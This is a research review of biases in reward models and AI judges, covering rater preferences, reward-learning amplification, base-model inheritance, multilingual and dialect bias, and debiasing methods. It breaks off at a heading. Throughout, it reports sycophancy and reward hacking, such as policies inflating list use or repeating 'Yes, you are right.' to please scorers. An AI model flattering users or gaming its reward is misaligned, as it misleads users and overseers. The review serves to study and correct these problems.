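A list of features drawn up in advance can miss what raters respond to. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to find the features instead. They turned each answer into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two answers' vectors in each pair. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks such vectors down into a few recurring components. A language model described each component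 in words, and the researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding word count constant. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the request | −31% |
| Helpful and Harmless | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| Reddit | definitive, unqualified answer | +8% |
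| PRISM (conversations about values) | asserts a definitive opinion | −8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48% |

Raters favored structured formatting fairly consistently, but whether they liked definitive answers depended on the dataset. Reddit users did, while PRISM's raters, who often discussed topics such as abortion and religion, preferred balanced answers.

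These are still correlations, and they can be misleading. In Community Alignment, for example, answers that emphasized sustainability won 34% less often, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that these answers probably lost because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. A reward model could still learn to penalize the topic everywhere.

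Changing the labels gives stronger evidence that they contribute to bias. Many arena voters had preferred harmful answers to refusals, so Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 such pairs and retrained the same kind of reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). The original labels had therefore caused much of the reward model's aversion to refusals.

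For agreeableness, the explanation that the bias comes from raters has become weaker. Agreeing with a user who is right is good, but earlier counts did not always separate this from agreeing with a user who is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The next table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two, minus how often it was the less agreeable.

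| User's claim | Helpful and Harmless | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference for more agreeable answers is weak overall and often appropriate, but the arena's figure for invalid moral claims is a clear exception. Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, so some may be voting for the model that agreed with them. If so, the bias comes from what voters like rather than from rushed judgments, and giving them more time per comparison would not remove it.

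### How learning enlarges a slight imbalance

A preference pair records which of two answers won, but not why. Suppose a reward model computes

r = a × correct + b × list,

where "correct" and "list" are 1 if the answer has the property and 0 otherwise. If every preferred answer is correct and contains a list, and every rejected answer is wrong and doesn't, the training loss depends only on a + b. The rewards (a = 3, b = 0) and (a = 0, b = 3) fit equally well, however many such pairs the developer collects. They differ once a policy writes a wrong answer with a list. This is what it means for preference data to leave the reward underdetermined, and why, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, a spurious feature can look the same as a relevant one.

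The data also contain no information about features that never differ within a pair. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and vary in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model asked for four answers with diverse values, so they vary more in topic and less in style. A reward model trained only on Community Alignment would have to extrapolate to many differences in style that its raters had little chance to judge.

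When several rewards fit almost equally well, the easier one to learn has an advantage. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, cite earlier findings that networks tend to learn simple patterns first. Suppose each pair has one correct and one wrong answer, and also one answer with a list and one without. Raters choose the correct answer in 80% of pairs and the one with the list in 55%, and the two cues are independent once we know which answer won. A reward model that recognized both features perfectly would fit the choices best with

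- a bonus for correctness of log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39
- a bonus for a list of log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20.

A correct answer without a list would then easily beat a wrong answer with one.

But a list is easy to detect, while recognizing a correct answer may require solving the problem. Suppose the questions are hard, and the network's estimate of which answer is correct is right in only 55% of pairs. That estimate matches the raters' choice in 0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 53% of pairs, so the bonus for the answer it favors is only log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12. The bonus for a list is still 0.20, which is larger, so the list determines the choice whenever the two cues conflict. The reward model now always picks the answer with the list, although raters did so only 55% of the time.

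The example also shows why skew can exaggerate a bias. If two versions of an answer differ only in that one uses a list, a bonus of 0.20 is enough for the reward model to score the one with the list higher every time. But even a bonus this small can change a policy a lot. With a KL penalty of β = 0.08, the bonus multiplies the odds of a list by e^2.5, or about 12, at the optimum. A policy that used lists in 8% of its answers would end up using them in 51%.

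Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, observed a change of about this size in the Helpful and Harmless conversations. Lists appeared in roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so they lost about as often as they won. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers contained lists when it was trained with each of three of the five reward models, or with the average of all five. A general preference for lists among the raters cannot explain this result. Raters may still have liked lists on some prompts and disliked them on others, in which case the reward models applied the preference for lists too widely.

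Their summarization experiments better fit the theory of a small imbalance. Raters had preferred summaries that were slightly longer and copied slightly more from the source, and training against the averaged reward models doubled both length and copying.

Good accuracy on held-out pairs gives little protection against biases from reward learning. For each model size, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times with different random seeds, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences. The accuracy of the 25 resulting reward models had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs chose the best of 16 new answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of these disagreements must have been near-ties. However, as a policy trained on one reward model's scores,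 the reward models agreed less and less about its answers, which suggests that they extrapolate differently to unfamiliar text.

### Inheritance from the pretrained model

Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed with each other more than those from different runs, even though the runs differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. Some of a reward model's preferences therefore depend on its state before it is trained on any preference data.

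Averaging reward models from several pretraining runs removes part of this variation. In one summarization test, best-of-n with five averaged reward models from different pretraining runs beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five from the same run and an average of 85.3% for single reward models. But averaging didn't stop outputs from getting longer or using more lists. Errors that remain after averaging are probably common to most of the models, so they more likely come from the shared data or training method than from chance differences between runs.

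Differences between model families can be larger. Christian and colleagues took ten highly ranked reward models, each based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and had them score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study had compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom". The ten models differed in a similar way, with Llama-based models ranking words about individual achievement higher and Gemma-based models ranking words about relationships higher. The underlying language models had the same tendencies in the probabilities they assigned to these words, even before instruction tuning.

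Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on the two bases with identical data and settings. With 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. With a different dataset, about 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap, but reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but that group's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its preferences.

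This is good evidence that reward models inherit values from their base models. It is less clear whether they also inherit preferences for surface features, because the experiments used one-word answers. When Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that small chat versions of Llama and Gemma gave to possible first words, the Markdown symbol for bold text distinguished Gemma most, ahead of "Love". Base models evidently differ in formatting habits, which hints that reward models might inherit them, but the researchers didn't test this.

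### Labels from AI judges

When an AI judge labels the preference pairs, its biases become a fourth source. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, AI judges chose the sycophantic version of an answer far more often than people did, so replacing human labels with AI labels could strengthen a preference for sycophancy that human raters hardly have.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a related route by using a judge's grades directly as the reward. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that tended to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. They then trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasized the values. Rubrics based on randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.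 The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can increase sycophancy, but it doesn't establish that a typical one does, because the researchers had looked for values likely to have this effect.

AI labels also make it harder to tell which biases come from human raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the choices in the Skywork data as made by humans, but the collection combines several datasets, and AI models may have produced some of the labels.

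### Which observations separate the explanations

Each explanation makes different predictions:

| Observation | If raters are the source | If learning is the source | If the base model is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge the same counterfactual pairs as the scorer | People favor the feature about as much | The scorer favors it more | The scorer favors it more |
| Same data and training, different base models | Similar bias | Similar bias | Different bias |
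| Experts relabel the crowd's pairs, followed by retraining | The bias shrinks, unless experts share the taste | The bias may persist | The bias persists |

Researchers have made the first two comparisons for some features. The third would help separate the effects of raters' haste and ignorance from their taste, but none of these studies had experts and crowdworkers choose between the same answers. Comparing datasets is a poor substitute because more than the raters differs. For example, the arena's voters and Community Alignment's raters differ in their preference for agreement, but they also saw different prompts and answers and had different instructions. The studies also don't measure exactly how much each source contributes to a bias, so any estimate is a matter of judgment, and the contributions vary by feature.

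For **length**, reward learning seems to contribute the most. In Singhal and colleagues' datasets, raters preferred longer answers only slightly, but the reward models favored them much more strongly. The choice of training data can also reverse the bias. Several newer reward models penalize verbosity, which Fein and colleagues attribute to developers' efforts to remove the preference for longer answers from the training data. A fixed preference inherited from the base model would not explain that reversal, though base models may still affect the strength of the bias.

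Raters explain more of the preference for **formatting**. They chose lists both in ordinary data and when the two versions had nearly the same content, and reward models disagreed with them least on this feature. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters prefer paragraphs to lists, and a reward model that gives each response a single score favors the majority's format for these people too. Reward learning must explain the growth in lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found, since their raters had no overall preference for lists.

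For **certainty**, the training recipe matters more than the base model. Fein and colleagues tested three reward models that share the Skywork recipe but have different bases, and all three almost always preferred the direct version of a wrong MMLU answer to the hedged one. AllenAI's reward model, which has the same Llama 3.1 base as one of the three but a different recipe, preferred the hedged version far more often. A recipe includes both the labels and the training method, so this comparison doesn't show whether the bias comes from raters or from reward learning. Human choices between the same pairs of answers would help, but Fein and colleagues did not collect them.

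The evidence on **agreeableness** is the most mixed. Human raters favor it weakly. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual pairs, reward models' preferences about when to favor the sycophantic version often differed from people's, so the models had not simply learned the raters' preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that a reward model trained on many valid claims correctly learns to reward agreement with them, then rewards agreement with invalid claims too. Testing this would require training reward models on data with different shares of valid claims and comparing how they score agreement with invalid ones.

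## Bias across languages, dialects and cultures

Until late 2024, researchers tested reward models almost entirely in English, the language of most preference data. A scorer that does well on an English benchmark may still rank answers less accurately in another language, give the same content a different score in that language, or apply one culture's norms to readers from another culture.

Suppose two scorers rate a good and a bad answer to the same question, each in English and in Swahili.

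| Scorer | English, good | English, bad | Swahili, good | Swahili, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

One scorer may rank Swahili answers wrongly, which a test on labeled pairs of Swahili answers would reveal. Another may pass that test but deduct a point from every Swahili answer, which only a comparison of the same answer in Swahili and English would reveal. The deduction makes no difference when every candidate answer is in Swahili, but it gives any English candidates an unearned advantage of one point.

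Neither test detects a bias toward one culture's norms. Suppose most readers in one country think people should open a present in front of the giver, and most in another consider it rude. A scorer that always prefers opening it will pass a translated test if the labels came from the first country, and only labels from the second would expose the error.

### Accuracy outside English

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-RewardBench* to measure accuracy in other languages, using Google Translate to translate about 2,900 preference pairs from RewardBench into 23 languages. They removed prompts that don't work in translation, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". All the scorers they tested did worse on the translated pairs than on the English originals. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 percentage points for prompted AI judges and by more than 8 for classifier reward models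 and for the implicit rewards of DPO-trained models. The largest drops were 6 points for the judges and more than 13 for the other two kinds.

These averages hide large differences between languages, especially for the classifiers.

| Scorer | Kind | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | AI judge | 83.5% | 81.9% (Persian) | 85.2% (French) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | AI judge | 75.5% | 73.2% (Korean) | 77.6% (French) |
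| URM Llama 3.1 8B | classifier | 76.2% | 64.0% (Hebrew) | 79.8% (Spanish) |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | classifier | 70.5% | 60.5% (Greek) | 75.5% (Portuguese) |
| Tülu 2.5 13B | classifier | 66.9% | 56.3% (Hindi) | 75.2% (Portuguese) |

URM Llama 3.1 8B has nearly the same average as Llama 3.1 70B but would be a much worse choice for Hebrew. It lost 21 points on ordinary chat and only 7 on reasoning. Among the top ten scorers, reasoning scores generally fell the least, perhaps because equations and code look much the same in every language.

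Some of the loss in accuracy comes from the translations. When Gureja and colleagues used a weaker translation model, accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than with Google Translate. That difference is close to the judges' average loss, so translation errors could explain much of it, though they probably can't explain a loss of 8 points or more.

According to *CroCo* (2026), two newer scorers, a Skywork reward model and a Qwen3.6 judge, outperform those in the original M-RewardBench tests. Training data seem to be part of the reason. *mR3* (2025) compares reasoning judges trained only on English data with judges trained on many languages. The English-only judges did best on the English benchmark but worse than the multilingual judges on three benchmarks that cover other languages.

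### Consistency across languages

Accuracy can be similar in two languages even if the scorer makes its mistakes on different questions. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, therefore checked whether five judges gave the same verdict on the same answer in different languages. They used five datasets with parallel text, covering 25 languages in total, and showed the judges only reference answers, which a perfect judge would always accept. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, treating each language as a separate rater:

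κ = (P_observed − P_chance) / (1 − P_chance).

P_observed is how often the verdicts in two languages agree, and P_chance is how often they would agree if the judge accepted answers at random at its usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Fu and Liu give an average kappa of about 0.3, although their 25 results for yes-or-no verdicts average 0.24 and those for grades from 1 to 5 average 0.17. These low values understate how often the verdicts agreed, because kappa measures only agreement beyond chance. On a reading-comprehension dataset, the multilingual model Aya Expanse accepted 96.9% of the answers. At that rate, verdicts in two languages would agree 93.9% of the time by chance, so its kappa of 0.30 corresponds to agreement about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54 on summaries, but it accepted 65.6% of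 them, and its verdicts in two languages agreed only about 79% of the time.

The math results are more worrying. The judges accepted only 56 to 85% of the correct answers, with kappas between 0.10 and 0.26. In one case, English and Telugu verdicts agreed almost exactly as often as they would by chance. Verdicts in European languages tended to agree more with those in English. Neither larger models nor Aya Expanse's multilingual training reliably improved consistency.

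Fu and Liu recommend a majority vote among three open models. The vote was more consistent than the worst of the three in eight of ten tests, but it beat the best one in only two. A developer who can identify the best judge for a task may therefore gain little from voting.

Many developers don't check how well an AI judge works in other languages. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists several studies that used a judge in these languages without comparing it with human raters. In one study that did make the comparison, agreement with people was significantly lower for Bengali and Odia.

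### Score shifts and preferences for English

Researchers disagree about whether text in languages with little training data gets lower or higher scores. Several studies from 2025 found that judges score it lower. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), which tests four judges and four reward models on parallel text, reports higher scores. The direction may depend on the scorer and on how researchers obtained the text.

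Other researchers had judges choose between answers in two languages. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, paired a correct and a wrong answer to exam questions, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. They told seven judges, including GPT-5.1, to ignore the language, and calculated

English preference = accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct.

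A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second has a preference of 20 points. When the question was in English, the judges mostly favored English answers. When it was in the other language, the results varied by judge. Aya Expanse still favored English almost every time, while M-Prometheus, a model trained as a multilingual judge, almost always favored the language of the question. Both preferences are errors under the judges' instructions, but a user who asks a question in Swahili would usually want the answer in Swahili.

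In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) found no general preference for English. Four judges compared a correct English answer with its Chinese translation and called a tie in 82 to 98% of cases. When they did choose, they picked the Chinese version more often. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, chose it 15.0% of the time and the English one 2.6%. But translating whole comparisons into Chinese changed 11 to 14% of the verdicts and lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

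The two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues' judges had to choose an answer, so even a slight preference could affect the result, whereas Yin's judges could declare a tie. Yin also tested only Chinese, for which models have plenty of training data.

Judges may favor English because it is more predictable to them (it has lower perplexity), which also appears to be why some favor their own text. For M-Prometheus, Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity explained only part of the preference for English. Adding language as a variable to their regression improved its predictions, especially for low-resource languages such as Yoruba. But they acknowledge that their perplexity measurements were noisy, which would make the separate effect of language look larger than it is.

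### African American Language

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 RewardBench items, both in the original mainstream English and translated into AAL. One program changed the grammar using rules that AAL speakers had checked, and another changed spellings to reflect pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

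All 17 reward models were less accurate on the African American Language (AAL) version than on the mainstream English version. Accuracy fell by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. On a question about a PIN, one model preferred a refusal in mainstream English but preferred an answer that gave out the number "1234" in AAL.

The researchers also compared the scores of the two versions of each response. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, with an average difference of between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations (Cohen's d). By the usual rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

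The result was different for 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly AAL posts from Twitter with mainstream versions by human translators. Nine models favored the AAL text, six favored the mainstream text, and two showed no clear preference. These texts were short and had no prompts, unlike the material reward models usually score. The AAL text was also the original in the Twitter pairs, whereas in the first test it was the translation. Awkward translation may therefore explain some of the preference for mainstream English in the first test. Raters had given the spelling program's output only 3.0 out of 5 for naturalness.

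Mire and colleagues tested whether reward model scores would steer a conversation toward mainstream English by keeping the prompt in African American Language (AAL) and changing only the dialect of the response. All the models scored the mainstream response higher (d between 0.34 and 0.85). They also favored mainstream responses to mainstream prompts, so they were not rewarding responses for matching the user's dialect.

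It is less clear that reward models should favor responses in African American Language (AAL). Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less appropriate for its role than one that used standard English. A preference for mainstream responses may therefore match what some of these users want, but users do not benefit when reward models rank AAL answers less accurately.

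### Cultural norms in reward models

M-RewardBench keeps the English preference labels, so it can't show whether people elsewhere would prefer a different answer. Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between the answers, and the speakers' choices matched the English labels on 80 to 87% of the sampled pairs. In most disagreements, the speaker chose a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. The researchers treated these choices as annotation errors, and agreement rose to between 94 and 98% after they refined the data. The disagreements may not be cultural, since English speakers also dislike refusals, but this procedure would hide any cultural difference.

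*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that tests scorers directly on cultural norms. It covers everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms in ten cultures, each with its own language. The scorer has to pick the best of four answers. The correct answer came from a model given a description of the right culture's norms, and the other three came from models given descriptions that didn't match.

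The best scorer, a large Qwen3 model used as a judge, was right 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Among the top ten models, the three classifier reward models scored highest on English but did less well in other languages. For example, INF-ORM, one of the three, scored 77.5% on English and 64.3% on Vietnamese, while the Qwen3 judge scored 71.5% on English and 78.4% on Vietnamese. Questions about values were the hardest.

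A wrong choice on CARB means the scorer accepted a norm that doesn't fit the culture, but the accuracy figures don't show which culture's norms it favors. The evidence that reward models make more mistakes about some cultures than others is therefore stronger than the evidence that they impose American norms on other cultures. Values also differ within a country, so treating one answer as correct for a whole country can misrepresent many of its people.

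### The problem with translated tests

Most of these results depend on translated text, which can bias them in either direction. A clumsy translation makes a good answer look worse. A translator may also correct mistakes in a bad answer, so that the original label no longer holds. For this reason, Yin told the translating model to keep every error, but checked the translations only mechanically, for problems such as missing text and changed numbers.

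*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, as a judge, tends to prefer machine-translated text to text written by people, especially in low-resource languages. This could explain part of the higher scores in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*. That paper describes the text of M-RewardBench as professionally translated by people, but Gureja and colleagues translated it with Google Translate. The same preference might explain why Yin's judges favored the Chinese versions.

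Zhou and colleagues tested judges on professionally translated exam questions, and the judges were still most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. Machine translation errors can't explain that result, though the questions came from an English-language exam.

Text originally written in the language or dialect would avoid the problem, but these studies use little of it. The clearest case is the Twitter posts used by Mire and colleagues, and results on those posts did not confirm the general preference for mainstream English. CARB draws on local material for some topics, but GPT-4o translated many of its prompts and language models wrote all the answers. A more convincing test would use prompts and answers written by native speakers, with preference labels from the same community.

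*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) found that translating answers into English before scoring them produced unreliable rewards, which it attributed to distortions in the translation.

### Effects on trained policies

Almost all of this evidence concerns scorers rather than the models trained with them. The main exception is CARB, for which Zhang and colleagues trained the same starting model with 17 reward models. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt. Reward models with higher CARB scores produced policies that did better on three multilingual tests of cultural knowledge and behavior. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%.

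This suggests that a reward model's cultural errors affect the policy, but the evidence is correlational. The reward models also differed in their base models and training data, and GPT-4o graded the policies' open-ended answers, so its own biases may have influenced the results.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found that preference training created disparities between English dialects and between opinions from different countries, but improved performance in several languages. They studied whole training procedures, so the results don't show how much of the disparity came from a biased scorer.

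The missing experiment on dialects is to train policies on reward models that differ only in their preference for mainstream English, then count how often each policy answers AAL prompts in AAL. Mire and colleagues scored existing text but did not train a policy. The studies of judges that favor English also did not measure whether a policy trained on the judges' scores starts to answer non-English prompts in English. With GRPO, a fixed deduction for Swahili cancels out if all the answers to a prompt are in Swahili, so the policy could learn to switch to English only if it already does so sometimes.

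## Debiasing reward models during training

Corrections such as ODIN and FiMi-RM target one known feature, length. Since 2024, researchers have also tried to train reward models that ignore many surface features at once, including features that nobody has identified. Some methods change the training data so that a surface feature no longer predicts which response is preferred. Others keep the data and add a penalty to the training objective. *HARVE* (2026) edits the scoring layer of a finished reward model without further training, and reports better results than fine-tuning.

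### Pairs in which the biased response loses

The most direct way to change the data is to add pairs in which the rejected response has the unwanted feature, as He and colleagues do for the biases that their explainer model finds. Like Bharadwaj and colleagues, they use a language model to add the feature to the rejected response, and they check that the preferred response is still clearly better. They report that the corrected reward models are harder to exploit and lose little general accuracy.

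Adding too many pairs in which a feature loses can turn the reward model's bonus for that feature into a penalty. Suppose a reward model can detect only whether a response contains a list, and the response with the list won 55 of 100 pairs. The best-fitting bonus for a list is log(55/45) = 0.20. Adding ten pairs in which the list loses makes the count 55 to 55 and reduces the bonus to zero. Adding fifty instead makes it 55 to 95, which gives a penalty of 0.55. The right number depends on how much readers like lists, and the added pairs contain no information about that. Bharadwaj and colleagues' fine-tuning seems to have overcorrected in this way for lists and sycophancy.

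### Responses borrowed from other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) debias reward models without needing a list of biases. They assume that quality depends on the prompt, while an artifact such as bold text is visible in the response alone. Ordinary preference data make the two hard to separate because both responses answer the same prompt. If the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by counting tokens, without using the prompt.

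RRM, short for robust reward model, shuffles the dataset twice, so that each prompt gets four responses written for other prompts in addition to its own two. The labels follow two rules:

- A prompt's own response beats a borrowed one, even if raters had rejected it.
- Two borrowed responses tie.

For each prompt, this produces eight new pairs with a winner and six ties. Across the dataset, every response wins four new pairs under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts, so a surface feature is equally common among the winners and losers of the new pairs. If the longer response wins 60 of 100 original pairs and about 400 of the 800 new ones, it wins 460 of 900, or 51%. Many of the new pairs are too easy to be useful, so the researchers scored half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2.

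They built their reward models on Gemma-2-9B. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose by 14 points on difficult chat pairs but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The tie rule may have caused part of this drop, because it treats a wrong calculation as equal to a correct one whenever both are off topic, even though the calculation is wrong under any prompt.

Liu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO on responses that each reward model had labeled. The table compares them, with lengths in characters.

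| Reward model | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Uncorrected win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 | 8.44 |

The policy trained with RRM wrote much shorter answers than the one trained with the ordinary reward model and still won slightly more often before any length correction. But ODIN, which targets only length, did about as well on MT-Bench, so much of RRM's benefit may come from correcting length bias. The ties made almost no difference.

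There is some evidence that the method also works on other features. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. In best-of-n sampling, RRM then chose responses with this opening less often than an ordinary reward model did. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which adds examples designed to fool the reward model, also found RRM's borrowed responses effective.

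Sycophancy is harder to remove this way because agreement depends on what the user said. In the added pairs, a flattering answer and a candid one both beat an off-topic response, so these pairs do not show which of the two is better. A reward model could also fit all the data by judging by relevance when only one response is on topic and by length when both are.

### Causal and neutral edits

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add examples of real differences in quality. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

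1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer to the question, such as factual accuracy.
2. Gemini rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. An improved version beats the original, and a worsened version loses to it. The researchers call these causal augmentations.
3. The method then places pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. These are the neutral augmentations.
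4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and the method keeps those on which it is wrong or unsure.

The neutral pairs correct a side effect of the edits. If making an answer less clear also makes it shorter, the reward model could learn to prefer length instead of clarity. When the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question, both are useless but still differ in length, so labeling them a tie teaches the reward model not to reward length.

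Pairs with a winner use the ordinary preference loss. For a tie with score difference d, the loss is

−½ [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ].

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and it rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points.

Bradley–Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B averaged 79.1% accuracy on RewardBench after ordinary training, 83.5% with RRM and 85.5% with Crome. The order was the same for two smaller base models. Crome's largest advantage over RRM was in safety (84.1% against 73.1%), while RRM did better on difficult chat pairs.

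Crome was also more accurate than RRM on reWordBench, which changes the wording or layout of test examples but not their meaning. In the version that compares two responses directly, Crome's accuracy was 19.8% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower. Crome's lead on reWordBench therefore comes mostly from higher accuracy in general, and only slightly from greater resistance to the changes.

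Some of that accuracy may be carried over from Gemini, which the researchers used to define quality and write the examples. When they used the weaker Gemma-3-27B instead, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6.

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome in best-of-n sampling but did not train a policy on its scores. With 32 candidates per prompt, GPT-4 judged the response Crome selected to be better in 45.5% of cases, the one RRM selected to be better in 22.0%, and the rest to be ties.

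### Reweighting examples during training

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edited responses only to decide how much weight to give each original pair. Before training, simple rules produce versions of each preferred response with plainer formatting, fewer words or a more neutral tone. A check discards versions that differ too much from the original, and edits to math and code must keep elements such as numbers.

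During training, the method compares the preferred response's lead over the rejected one before and after each edit. It calculates

s = average change in the lead + μ × share of edits that reverse the preference,

weight = max(0.1, 1 − γs),

where μ and γ are constants, with γ set to 1. Suppose the preferred response leads by 0.5 points, and two edited versions lead by 0.4 and −0.1. The changes are 0.1 and 0.6, which average 0.35, and one of the two edits reverses the preference. If μ is 0.2, s is 0.45 and the pair gets a weight of 0.55. The reward model therefore learns less from pairs on which it currently relies on surface features.

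The weights have to be recalculated as the reward model changes. With Qwen3-4B as the base, updated weights raised accuracy on RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of right and wrong answers, from 69.0% to 73.1%. Weights calculated only once, before training, lowered it to 66.4%, probably because the untrained model's scores did not yet show which pairs would encourage shortcuts. With the larger Qwen3-8B, updated weights raised RM-Bench accuracy from 72.2% to 74.2% but hardly changed accuracy on RewardBench 2 (67.9% to 68.0%).

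The weights also depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score would double the average change in the lead and reduce the weights, even though the reward model's rankings would stay the same. DynaCF edits only preferred responses, so it can miss surface features in rejected responses. The researchers did not train a policy on the resulting reward models.

### Making scores independent of a feature

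Other methods leave the data alone and penalize any statistical dependence between the score and a named feature. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for what they call counterfactual invariance:

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′,

where T(z) is the prompt and response as they would be if the feature had the value z. For length, this means that a response would keep its score if it were longer or shorter.

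Training for this property directly would require rewriting every response at many lengths. The researchers instead require only that scores be statistically independent of the feature. They sort responses into bins, for example by length, and minimize

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + λ × Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′),

where P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, the sum runs over pairs of bins, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, looks for a function whose average differs as much as possible between two distributions. Suppose short answers score 1 or 3 equally often and long answers always score 2. The average score is 2 in both groups, but the average squared score is 5 for the short answers and 4 for the long ones, so MMD can detect a difference that a comparison of averages would miss.

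A conditional version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses, so scores can still vary with length if raters chose longer answers more often.

Wang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B and evaluated policies trained with PPO. To test sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected one in the rest. With an ordinary reward model, the policy included the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional one to 19.8%. For length, both versions gave higher win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. The average effect of race, gender and age on the policy's decisions in a discrimination test also fell, from 0.121 to 0.058 with the unconditional version and 0.084 with the conditional one.

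### Mutual information

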